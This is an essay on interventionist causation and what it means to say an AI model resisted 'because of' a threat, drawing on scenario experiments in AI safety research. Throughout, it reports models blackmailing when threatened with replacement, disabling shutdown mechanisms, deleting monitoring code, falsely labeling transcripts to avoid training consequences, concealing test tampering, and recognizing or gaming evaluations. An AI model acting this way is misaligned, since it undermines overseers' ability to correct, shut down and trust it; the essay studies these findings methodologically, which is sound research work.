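# Interventionist causation and higher-level explanations of AI behavior

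## What it means to say that a model resisted because of a threat

Interventionism is the view that X causes Y when some suitable manipulation of X would change Y, or the probability of Y. The philosopher James Woodward gave the view its best-known form in 2003. AI safety researchers now reason in much the same way. They write a scenario for a language model, change one feature of it, and run the model on both versions. If the behavior differs, they conclude that the model acted "because of" that feature. A typical conclusion is "the model resisted because of a replacement threat". This can mean at least three things, and evidence that establishes one of them may leave the others unresolved.

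### The experiment behind the sentence

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. In a scenario experiment, the prompt describes a job and a workplace, and the model acts as an agent, so some of its output counts as an action, such as sending an email or closing a file. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 such scenarios for *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. In one of them, the model works as a security analyst reviewing a batch of monitoring alerts. One alert concerns an AI system copying itself out of its owner's control, and the experimenters record whether the model escalates the alert or lets it pass. In experiments of this kind, "resistance" means output that works against what the people in the scenario want, whatever the reason the model produced it.

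The threat is another piece of text in the scenario. One version of the scenario contains documents about decommissioning the AI and deleting its data. Other versions contain no threat, a threat to a different AI, or a milder threat, such as a restriction on what the model can do. A feature that experimenters vary in this way is a scenario factor. In causal inference, it is called a variable, which is something that can take at least two values. Here, T = 1 means that a run contains the replacement threat, T = 0 means that it contains no threat, and R = 1 means that the model resists.

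Experimenters would learn very little from running each version once, because the same prompt can lead to resistance on one run and compliance on the next. At every step, a language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software samples one at random according to those probabilities. Experimenters therefore run each version many times (Järviniemi and colleagues collected more than 600,000 runs across their scenarios and models) and check whether P(R = 1 | T = 1), the probability of resistance given the threat, differs from P(R = 1 | T = 0), the probability without it.

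Suppose the model resists in 40 runs out of 100 with the threat and in 10 out of 100 without it. The threat raised the probability of resistance from roughly 0.1 to 0.4. This is a claim about rates, whereas "the model resisted because of a threat" sounds like a claim about a particular episode. Some of those 40 runs would probably have ended in resistance without the threat, and the comparison does not show which ones.

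### Three readings of "because of the threat"

The claim that a model resisted because of a threat can be read in three ways. On the text reading, the threatening text made a difference to the model's behavior, whatever happened between the two. On the representation reading, the model's internal representation of a threat made the difference, so the same text would not have had this effect if the model had not represented it as threatening. On the motive reading, the model resisted in order to avoid being replaced.

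An invented case shows how the text reading can be true while the motive reading is false. An AI agent manages a company's mail accounts, and an employee emails it to ask for the administrator password. In some runs, the inbox also contains a notice that a new system will replace the agent on Friday. The agent refuses the request in 10 out of 100 runs without the notice and in 40 out of 100 with it, so the notice made a difference. But suppose the agent refuses just as often when the notice says that the payroll software will be replaced instead. A sudden announcement of change followed by a request for a password looks like fraud, and the agent was trained to refuse requests that look like fraud. The notice therefore didn't increase refusals by giving the agent a motive to protect itself. The representation reading is also false, because the model registered a likely fraud rather than a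 threat to itself.

Something similar happened in one of the institute's scenarios, though the factor there was a conflict of goals rather than a threat. An employee asks an AI assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and time is short. The study's most recent models from Anthropic's Claude family almost always sent the email when their goals didn't conflict with the company's, but often failed to when they did. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models were often asking the user for clarification before going ahead, which is fairly sensible in a tense situation. They concluded that benign reasons might explain the large effect. They also write "unsanctioned behaviour" throughout instead of "misaligned behaviour", because "misaligned" suggests that the model's values differ from those of humans, and their observations often allow other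 explanations.

The motive reading can be false even when the representation reading is true. David, Rustem and Taywon's *Extending performative misalignment* describes models as able to infer from a prompt what its author expects and to adjust their output to win approval. Such a model could represent the threat, take it as a cue that a story about a threatened AI calls for resistance, and resist to win approval.

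A model that acts in order to avoid replacement must in some way register that replacement is possible. But a model with this motive need not behave differently in the two versions. If it expected replacement in every scenario, regardless of the documents, it might resist equally often with and without the notice, and the experiment would find no effect of the text.

### Between the prompt and the behavior

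Training sets a language model's weights, which then stay the same from one run to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular prompt on its way to the next-word probabilities, so they change when the prompt does. The representation reading is the claim that some pattern in the activations stands for a threat and contributes to the resistance.

Researchers need separate evidence to show that a network contains information about a threat and that it uses that information, as Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. Researchers can train a probe, a second, smaller program, to tell from the activations whether a prompt had some property, such as containing a threat. If the probe succeeds, the information is probably there, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare the case to throwing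 block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To find out whether a pattern of activation does anything, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. The model samples this text word by word, like the rest of its output, and the text may not be faithful to the process that led to the action. So if a model writes that it must prevent its own replacement and then blocks the replacement, the written reasoning does not by itself establish the motive.

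A model's written reasoning can mention a consideration that did not influence its behavior, so Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, treat it with caution. One of their experiments shows a way to check it. They asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions, when it had refused on ethical grounds. The prompt added that transcripts labeled "non-compliant" would be used to discourage such behavior in future models. Several Claude models mentioned this consequence in their reasoning and then gave the false label "compliant". Their reasoning suggested that the consequence had influenced the label. To test this, the researchers changed the prompt so that the "compliant" label would discourage the behavior instead. The share of false labels from Claude Mythos Preview fell from 85.6% to 16.7%.

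### Levels of description

Words like "activation", "threat" and "motive" belong to different levels of description. The same run is a long series of multiplications, the processing of information about a planned replacement, and perhaps an attempt to stay in service. Describing it as matrix multiplication or next-word prediction cannot settle which causal mechanisms are at work in the model, so the description is not evidence for or against a motive. People sometimes dismiss talk of motives by saying that the model is only predicting the next word. Millière and Buckner call this kind of mistake the Re-description Fallacy.

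Philosophers often describe the relation between levels as supervenience, meaning that the higher-level state cannot differ unless the lower-level state differs too. A standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a painting and its perfect forgery. If the two canvases are alike in every microphysical respect, they must also have the same arrangement of colors and shapes, and nobody can change the arrangement without changing the microphysics. Similarly, if two runs of a model have the same weights and activations, the model registers a threat in both or in neither. The outputs may still differ, because the activations fix only the probabilities from which the output is sampled. Activations can also differ while the higher-level state stays the same. A notice in English and the same notice in French will produce different activations, but both may lead the model to register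 the same threat.

Supervenience is a fairly weak relation, a pattern of covariation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* records an early worry that it might only indicate that one thing determines another, without being the determining relation. Supervenience therefore leaves open which level is causally responsible for an effect, which leaves room for the causal exclusion argument that the lower level is wholly responsible.

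### Three bodies of work

Explaining what "because of the threat" means draws on literatures that developed largely separately. One is Woodward's account of causal explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes its root idea as the view that causes are handles for manipulating their effects. The manipulation must be an intervention, which roughly means that it affects the supposed effect, if at all, only through the supposed cause.

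For Woodward, a causal explanation must also answer what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. By the same standard, anyone who says that a model resisted because of a threat should be able to say how often it would have resisted if the threat had been milder or had concerned another system. In the invented case of the mail agent, the motive reading leads to the wrong answer to one such question, about the payroll software.

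The dispute over whether mental states cause anything is much older. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how an immaterial soul could move a body, given that motion seemed to require contact. Most philosophers have since stopped believing in souls, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), the problem now concerns mental properties. If someone intends to go to the cinema and gets into the car, the question is whether the intention caused this because it was an intention to go to the cinema, or whether the brain did everything and the intention was a by-product. Epiphenomenalists hold that physical events cause mental states, which have no physical effects themselves. Many philosophers think that beliefs and desires could not explain behavior if this were so. The same applies to the motive reading, since even if a model wished to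 go on running, it resisted because of that wish only if the wish made some difference to what it did.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe scenario experiments, published since 2024, in which language models concealed their capabilities, resisted modification during training, interfered with their own shutdown and, in 2025, resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. Critics have called this work anecdotal and said it lacks clear hypotheses and proper control conditions.

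Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* has since reported a blackmail rate of zero on the company's own test for every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward, whereas the earlier Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. In a passage of its Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that the model often remarked that it was in a test when given these scenarios, and that the company did not trust the results to represent behavior in real situations of this kind. So a model may refrain from blackmail because it has no motive for it, or because it has recognized a well-known test. In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues also reported failures in new simulated settings, including one in which a model secretly disabled an experiment it had objected to.

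### Why the answer matters

Suppose a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors its actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such incidents, opens with this case. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the software faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model was deliberately removing oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection. The essay calls an action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realizing it.

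In shutdown experiments, models working through math problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated this apparent self-preservation and found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The behavior disappeared once the prompt said that the shutdown instruction came first. One would not expect that clarification to stop a model that was trying to protect itself, at least not reliably.

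A company that mistakes a model's confusion for self-protection may pay for restrictions it does not need, and repeated false alarms make the next alarm less credible. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will fix the prompt and believe it has solved the problem. The failure may also have served no goal at all. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goals or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. If they fail in the second way, the sensible precautions are presumably closer to those for unreliable machinery than to those for an adversary.

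The same difference matters for training. If only the text reading is true, a developer can reasonably aim to break the link between this sort of text and this sort of behavior. If the motive reading is true, the same motive could produce different misbehavior in a situation that nobody trained on. Anthropic found that training on scenarios closely resembling its tests, using only responses in which the model behaved well, lowered the rate of misbehavior from 22% to 15%. Rewriting those responses to also discuss the model's values and ethics lowered it to 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial test scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

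## What counts as an intervention on a scenario

On Woodward's definition, a replacement threat causes resistance if and only if some possible intervention on the threat would change the probability of resistance. An experimenter who adds the threat and sees more resistance has manipulated the threat, but not every manipulation is an intervention.

Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show how a manipulation can mislead. In the first, falling atmospheric pressure lowers a barometer's reading and brings on a storm, so low readings precede storms without causing them. An experimenter who turns the dial by hand would normally break this link. But if the experimenter checks the pressure first and sets the dial to match, low readings will still precede storms, and the dial will look like a cause. In the second, patients take a drug that has no effect of its own and recover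 because of the placebo effect, so taking the drug is correlated with recovery but does not cause it.

An AI company could repeat the barometer mistake with its own records. If its staff send replacement notices mainly to agents that have already been uncooperative, runs with a notice will show more resistance than runs without one, even if no agent ever reacted to a notice. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(R = 1 | T = 1) is the rate of resistance among runs that happen to contain the threat, while P(R = 1 | do(T = 1)) is the rate when an intervention has put the threat there. The two rates differ in the company's records but are equal in a well-run scenario experiment. This is why researchers can infer a causal effect from the difference in resistance rates between experimental runs with and without the threat.

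### Woodward's four conditions

Suppose that a process I changes X, and somebody wants to know whether X causes Y. Woodward counts I as an intervention if it meets four conditions:

- I alone determines the value of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it.
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves Y's other causes as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

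The conditions themselves use causal terms, so they cannot define causation in terms of anything simpler. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, accepts this but denies that the circularity is vicious. To check the conditions, one has to know how I works and what else affects Y, but not already know whether X affects Y. This means that nobody can test a causal claim without taking some others for granted.

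A prompt edit meets most of these conditions well. The experimenter writes the entire context, so only the edit determines whether it contains the notice. Experimenters have less control in drug trials, because patients forget their pills or get the drug somewhere else. The nearest equivalent in a scenario experiment is a notice in a file that the model may not open, because the edit determines what the file contains but not whether the model reads it.

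A common cause of the edit and the behavior is also easy to rule out. A team could introduce one by running every version with a threat in March and every version without one in April, after the provider had updated the model. Running the versions in random order removes the problem. The other causes of the behavior stay the same because both versions use the same weights, sampling settings and surrounding text. A patient cannot undo having taken a drug, but researchers can run the same model on both versions hundreds of times, since it keeps no memory of an earlier run unless somebody puts one in the prompt.

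The edit may still affect behavior through something other than the variable the researchers have in mind. This is a minor concern on the text reading, because the variable is the presence of those particular words and the edit changed nothing else. But if the variable is a threat of replacement, the words may work by some other route, as the drug trial did through the patients' expectations.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, faced the same question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They asked the model who was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, and over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and left the ages and skills alone, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender. The swap counts as an intervention on gender only if it changed nothing else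 that mattered, and Matton and colleagues explicitly assume that each concept in a question can change without affecting the others. This is plausible for a few words in a short question, but less so for a replacement notice, which may also introduce a deadline, a workplace conflict and a hint that the scenario is a test.

### Total, direct and contributing causes

Even with a perfectly clean edit, "the threat causes resistance" can mean different things, because a cause may affect the same outcome by more than one route. Suppose that a notice raises the rate of resistance by 20 percentage points, other things being equal. Suppose it also leads the model to suspect a test in half of the runs, and that this suspicion lowers the rate by 40 points. (The numbers are invented.) With X for the notice, Z for the suspicion and Y for the rate of resistance, leaving out whatever the rate would be anyway:

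Z = bX and Y = aX + cZ, where a = 20, b = 0.5 and c = −40.

The overall effect of the notice is a + bc = 20 − 20 = 0, so adding it does not change the rate.

The notice is therefore not a total cause of resistance. Something is a total cause if intervening on it in some way would change the effect while everything downstream responds normally. But the notice is a direct cause, because changing it would change the rate if a separate intervention held the suspicion fixed. It is also a contributing cause through the suspicion, because it affects the rate along that route when the other route is held constant. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables are in the causal model. If the researchers added a variable for the AI's written reasoning, part of the "direct" effect might run through it.

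Comparing runs with and without a notice measures the total effect, so a result of zero could mean that two strong effects cancel. Something like this could be happening in Anthropic's blackmail test, since the recent Claude models that never blackmailed anyone also often wrote that they were in a test.

Researchers can sometimes isolate one route, as Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did in *Thought Branches* for the route through a model's written reasoning. They gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions, with or without a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the model's rate of choosing that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they found a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted its first sentence into a prompt without the hint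 and sampled the rest 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

The more reasoning the researchers pasted in from runs with the hint, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. These prompts did not contain the hint, so any effect it still had must have come through the reasoning it had shaped. The hint was therefore a contributing cause, even though no sentence mentioned it. Researchers could measure the effect that bypasses the written reasoning by keeping the hint in the prompt and supplying reasoning from a run without it.

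### Causes relative to a background

The effect of changing X often depends on the values of Y's other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore defines a causal effect relative to background circumstances B. When chance plays a part, the effect of changing X from x′ to x is the expected value of Y with X set to x minus its expected value with X set to x′, both in B. X is a cause of Y in B if this difference is nonzero for some pair of values of X. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the expected value is its probability.

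In an invented example, a model is working on a task. Its instructions are either ambiguous or clear about whether it must accept being switched off, and the scenario may or may not include a threat to replace the model.

| Instructions | Resistance without threat | Resistance with threat | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.9 |
| Clear | 1% | 1% | 0 points | 1 |

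The odds of resistance are the probability that the model resists divided by the probability that it does not. When the instructions are ambiguous, the odds are 0.3/0.7 (about 0.43) with the threat and 0.1/0.9 (about 0.11) without it. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or about 3.9. An odds ratio of 1 means that the threat makes no difference.

The threat is a total cause of resistance when the instructions are ambiguous, but not when they are clear. It might still be a contributing cause under clear instructions if two of its effects happened to cancel out, but a simpler explanation is that clear instructions leave very little for the threat to influence. Without a specified background, "Replacement threats cause resistance" is true here only in the weak sense that they do so in at least one background.

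Averaging the rows does not help much, because the average depends on which scenarios somebody chose to include. If half of all scenarios have clear instructions, the threat raises the average rate from 5.5% to 15.5%, a 10-point effect that is correct for neither row. If nine in ten have clear instructions, the effect shrinks to 2 points.

When the effect of one factor depends on another, statisticians call this an interaction. Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose the threat had raised resistance under clear instructions from 1% to 3.75%. The odds ratio would again be about 3.9, so on that scale the threat would have the same effect in both rows. In percentage points, the effects would differ, at 20 and 2.75. Distinguishing this case from the one in the table would also take many runs. At a true rate of 3.75%, about 11% of batches of 100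 runs would contain no more than one case of resistance. A researcher who finds one case in 100 runs with the threat and one in 100 without it has therefore not shown that the threat has no effect.

The clarity of the instructions is also a cause of resistance, with or without the threat. In the worst cell of the table, removing the threat alone reduces resistance from 30% to 10%, while clarifying the instructions alone reduces it to 1%, much as clarification removed the behavior in the shutdown experiments. A company that investigated only threats would miss the more effective change.

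### The funding email

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues ran a real experiment with many more factors. They asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve an email pitching a Myanmar-based firm to investors. Among the firm's documents, the model finds a legal review showing that the firm's main client is a government security agency, which uses the product to monitor ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, the model added these concerns to the email, which the researchers count as whistleblowing. Sometimes it instead improved the email as asked, and sometimes it refused.

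They then changed the scenario in various ways:

| Change to the scenario | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| No change | 65% |
| The client monitors vehicles instead of people, which removes the ethical content | 35% |
| No sentence about an automated workflow with little human review | 51% |
| The review rules out financial harm to investors | 54% |
| Disclosure would probably ruin the firm | 57% |
| The review describes the operations as lawful | 56% |
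| The firm is in Sweden | 59% |
| Several major factors removed together | about 3% |
| The review contains nothing troubling | 0% |

The last row shows that the troubling material as a whole is a total cause of whistleblowing. Within it, the ethical content has the largest effect. But the 65% can't be divided into shares, with 30 points assigned to ethics, because the drops for ethics, the workflow, investors, the law and the country add up to 70 points. If a run depends on two factors at once, removing either one prevents the whistleblowing, so the run counts toward both drops.

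Changing the country raises the opposite problem. In the original scenario, moving the firm to Sweden lowered the rate by only 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Singh and colleagues repeated the change after removing several stronger factors. They also varied a remark in the legal review that the firm's investor materials describe the client relationship vaguely and don't identify who uses the product.

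| | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Remark about vague description present | 18% | 13% |
| Remark absent | 19% | 3% |

Removing the remark alone has no visible effect, and changing the country alone has a small one. Doing both nearly eliminates whistleblowing. Each factor seems to serve as a backup for the other. The odds ratio for Myanmar against Sweden is 1.3 in the original scenario and 1.5 in the upper row of this table, but 7.6 in the lower row. The last figure is imprecise because, at a rate of 3%, a few more runs either way would change it a lot. Still, anyone who had tested the country only in the original scenario would probably have ruled it out as a factor.

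Geneticists face the same difficulty. If one set of genes produces a trait and another set takes over when it fails, disabling the first set leaves the trait in place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a geneticist can find the cause by holding the backup genes inactive while varying the others.

The researchers also changed who would receive the email while holding the surveillance content constant. The model disclosed the concerns in 88% of runs when writing to the firm's board, 65% for new investors and 56% for a prospective buyer of the company. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. The recipient variable has many values, and the size of the effect depends on which two are compared. Changing the recipient from landlords to the board raises the rate by 77 percentage points, while changing it from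 a regulator to a reporter raises it by 6.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the model was mainly protecting recipients who had money at stake. If it had wanted to hold the firm to account, the rates for the regulator and the reporter would probably have been higher. They also went back to 70 runs in which the model had warned investors and asked it to choose between the two explanations, and it chose protection every time. They treat this only as supporting evidence, since answering a direct question is different from acting in the scenario. The pattern across recipients rules out a uniform objection to surveillance, which would have produced similar rates for everyone.

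All these effects also depend on the model. DeepSeek v3.2 never blew the whistle in this scenario, so removing the ethical content could not lower its rate of whistleblowing.

### From a rate to a single run

In the invented example with ambiguous instructions, the experiment shows that threats raise the rate of resistance from 10% to 30%. If one run contained the threat and ended in resistance, did the threat cause it?

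About 30 of every 100 runs with the threat end in resistance, and about 10 would have done so without it. Even if all 10 are among the 30, the threat made the difference in the other 20. So it made the difference in at least two-thirds of the resisting runs, and possibly in all of them.

The rates alone don't determine how many of the runs that resisted with the threat would have resisted without it. Suppose the software draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each run. If the model resists when the number is below 0.1 without the threat and below 0.3 with it, a third of the runs that resisted with the threat would have resisted anyway. If it instead resists above 0.9 without the threat and below 0.3 with it, none of them would have. Both mechanisms produce rates of 10% and 30%, so repeating the experiment can't distinguish them.

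Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two causal models can make the same predictions about every intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a particular case. An intervention only produces fresh samples. To find out how a particular output would have been different under a change, one has to make the change while keeping the same random draws.

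Ravfogel and colleagues propose a way to generate counterfactual texts. A language model gives every possible next word a score. Their method adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the word with the highest total, which reproduces the model's ordinary probabilities exactly. Given a finished text, the method infers random numbers that could have produced it, then reuses them with the altered model. But other sampling procedures would give the same probabilities and different counterfactual texts. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice by its simplicity and its long use in research on human decisions. Those are reasonable grounds, but neither shows what the altered model would have written in this run on the software that produced the original text.

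A developer who had saved the random seed could replay the actual run without the threat to learn what the software would have done in that run. But once the replay differs from the original by a single word, the same random draws are applied to different text. Whether the replay ends in resistance may then depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which the sampler lists its vocabulary.

This difficulty disappears when the effect never occurs without the cause. Kimi K2.5 never blew the whistle when the legal review was unremarkable, so every whistleblowing run depended on the troubling material, or nearly every run if the true rate without that material is slightly above zero. For the ethical content alone, the rates imply only that at least 30 of every 65 whistleblowing runs, or 46%, depended on it.

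Researchers can get closer to one episode by keeping part of it and resampling the rest. Singh and colleagues took a run in which another model, DeepSeek R1, concealed that an earlier instance of itself had tampered with a test. They sampled 50 continuations from just before and just after each sentence of its reasoning. One sentence, in which R1 wrote that the earlier instance had already done the tampering, raised the rate of concealment by about 21 percentage points. This is a causal claim about a sentence in a particular run, although it still concerns a probability. The estimate is also rough, because the standard error can be as large as 10 points with 50 samples on each side, and the researchers were reporting the highest-scoring sentences.

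Backup causes make single cases even harder. In a standard example, one gunman shoots the victim, and a second would have fired if the first had not. The victim would have died either way, yet the first gunman's shot killed him. Woodward's 1997 paper sets particular events aside partly because of such cases. Later interventionist accounts hold the backup fixed at what it actually did. With the second gunman held fixed as not firing, whether the victim dies depends on whether the first one shoots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this strategy handles many but not all of the standard counterexamples.

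Something similar happens within a model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues took 20 blackmail runs from each of four reasoning models, removed sentences one at a time, and sampled 100 continuations for each. Removing a sentence often did not remove its idea, because the models restated it later. By the ordinary measure of a sentence's effect, every kind of sentence looked about equally important. When the researchers counted only continuations in which the idea never came back, sentences that formed a plan mattered most, and statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail.

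This method holds the backup fixed, as the philosophers' method does, but it also selects continuations by how they turned out. Continuations in which an idea never returns may differ in other ways from those in which it does, so some of the measured effect could come from the selection.

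## When one edit changes several things at once

An experimenter who adds a replacement notice to a prompt knows which words have changed, but usually draws a conclusion about a threat. A threat can be written in many ways, and each may also change something else. Such an edit can be an ambiguous manipulation, meaning a change intended to alter one variable that also alters others, or whose effects depend on how it is made.

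### Two kinds of cholesterol

In the standard example, from medicine, researchers find that people with high total cholesterol have more heart disease, and they recommend diets that lower total cholesterol. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. One diet might lower mostly LDL and another mostly HDL, so both would lower the total but have opposite effects on heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation ambiguous when fixing the value of a variable doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that affect the outcome.

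Their case is hypothetical, but *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes a real one. Some diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease, and others found that it raised the risk, because the diets had changed different components of total cholesterol.

Spirtes and Scheines work through two versions of the example with invented probabilities:

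| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease, version 1 | Risk of heart disease, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In version 1, a medium total doesn't determine the risk, which is 10% if HDL is the high component and 80% if LDL is. A randomized trial would not reveal this if every treated patient took a drug that raised HDL. The trial would find a 10% risk, and the data would not show that another drug could have produced 80%. Spirtes and Scheines consider the single figure misleading and would rather give the whole range or answer "can't tell".

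In version 2, only total cholesterol matters for heart disease, so it makes no difference how a doctor brings the total to medium. They call the treatment's effect on heart disease determinate. The same treatment can still have an indeterminate effect on something else. In their example, HDL also causes a different disease, with a risk of 90% when HDL is high and 20% when it is low. Total cholesterol would then be enough to predict heart disease but not the other disease.

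"Replacement threat" may, like total cholesterol, combine several variables that have different effects. A notice can describe the model's deletion or its archiving, and a successor that will share the model's goals or reverse them. If deletion notices raise resistance and archiving notices do not, the measured effect of "a replacement threat" depends on which notice the researchers used.

Singh and colleagues found something similar in a variant of their funding email. The firm's drones now monitored people whom a government wanted to relocate for new infrastructure, and the model blew the whistle in 62% of runs. Adding a general statement that the operations were lawful lowered the rate to 33%. Adding instead a legal assessment that cited particular statutes lowered it only to 46%. Both additions conveyed that the operations were legal, and the researchers are unsure why the vaguer one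 had the larger effect. Someone who had tried only one of them would have estimated the effect of legality at either 29 or 16 percentage points, depending on which one they tried.

Naming the components does not always solve the problem. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) explains that LDL is very difficult to measure directly, so doctors estimate it from other values. Researchers also have no direct measure of how threatening a model finds a notice.

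### What else a replacement notice changes

Philosophers call a manipulation fat-handed when it changes other causes of the effect along with the one it was aimed at. Suppose a drug raises both HDL and blood pressure. It is clear which kind of cholesterol the drug changes, but the patients' hearts will respond to both changes. So the drug is not an intervention on HDL, because it also affects the heart through blood pressure, independently of HDL.

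*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers a test for whether an action has changed a single variable. Under this test, an action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol alone only if heart disease keeps the relation to total cholesterol it had before the action. The test requires data on how the two variables are normally related. Notices that threaten an AI model are probably too rare in ordinary use to provide such data on how they relate to the model's behavior.

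A replacement notice can be fat-handed in several ways. It makes the prompt longer. It also adds drama to an uneventful office scenario, and a model may continue a dramatic text in a dramatic way. The notice may hint at what the tester wants. It may also reveal that the scenario is a test, because real mailboxes rarely contain messages about the fate of the software reading them, so a model could reasonably infer that someone put the notice there to see what it would do.

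Singh and colleagues distinguish two forms of this last problem. With evaluation awareness, a model infers that it is being tested for a specific property and changes its behavior to game the result. With simulation awareness, it only notices that the setting feels artificial. They consider simulation awareness less serious, since a model that doesn't know what the researchers are measuring has no clear way to influence the result. In the funding email scenario, Kimi K2.5 wrote in fewer than 10% of runs that it might be in a test, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. The researchers took this as a sign of simulation awareness and excluded those runs from their analysis.

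This comparison relies on what the model wrote. If Kimi K2.5 suspected a test in every run but mentioned it in only a few, the two groups would behave alike however much the suspicion mattered. Leaving runs out can also distort a comparison. Suppose a replacement notice raises the share of runs with a remark about testing from 5% to 40%. Dropping those runs keeps 95% of the runs without the notice but only the least suspicious 60% of the runs with it, so the remaining groups differ in more than the notice. This was not a serious problem in the funding email scenario, where the share was small throughout, but it could be in a scenario that models recognize as a test more often.

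### The same problem in survey experiments

Political scientists face this problem when they ask people about hypothetical situations. To test whether people are less willing to attack a country because it is a democracy, they might describe a country developing nuclear weapons, tell half the respondents that it is a democracy and the other half that it is not, and ask whether they would support a military strike. But respondents who read "a democracy" may also imagine a rich European ally.

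Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, name the assumption that such studies need. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if they leave respondents with the same beliefs about all the background features. Assigning the versions at random does not make them information equivalent. Dafoe and colleagues compare the assumption to the exclusion restriction in statistics, which requires that a randomized change affect the outcome only through the variable of interest. They found any awareness of the problem in only 14% of the published scenario experiments they reviewed.

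In 2015 they gave 3,080 Americans the nuclear scenario and asked them about ten background features, including the country's region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. They asked what these had been ten years earlier, so that respondents would be less likely to see them as results of democracy. In the basic version, the two groups' beliefs differed on all ten. Respondents could reasonably treat the word "democracy" as evidence about such features, because democracies do tend to be richer and to trade more with the United States.

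The researchers then tried three remedies. Asking respondents to think about the situation in the abstract had almost no effect. Specifying the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but not on religion or oil reserves. Extra details can also make the problem worse. If the scenario is set in the Middle East, for instance, the word "democracy" becomes stronger evidence about the country's religion.

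Making democracy a matter of chance worked best. In this version, an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president survives and so does the democracy, or the president dies and the military takes over. Where a bullet lands is poor evidence about a country's wealth or religion, and most of the differences in belief became much smaller. But a president who survives a shooting may attract sympathy, a new side effect. To check this, the researchers wrote a version in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy, and they got a similar result. People were less willing to attack a democracy in every design, so the basic version had led to the right conclusion despite its flaw.

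Language models draw the same kind of inference. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had models play a person of a given age and sex who discusses a book or film with an AI agent. The agent was biased in favor of the work in one version and against it in the other. The researchers then asked the simulated person about things that such a conversation could not change in a real person, such as race and citizenship. The answers often differed between versions, so the agent was in effect talking to different people. In the film experiment, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little of this drift. Lin and colleagues attribute drift to a model's skill at inferring unstated context, so more capable models may well be more prone to it.

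Survey researchers also worry that participants will guess the hypothesis and try to confirm it. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the experimenter was looking for. Telling them did not change the treatment effects. The same may not hold for language models, because developers train them to do what the user wants.

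### Failing an arithmetic test on purpose

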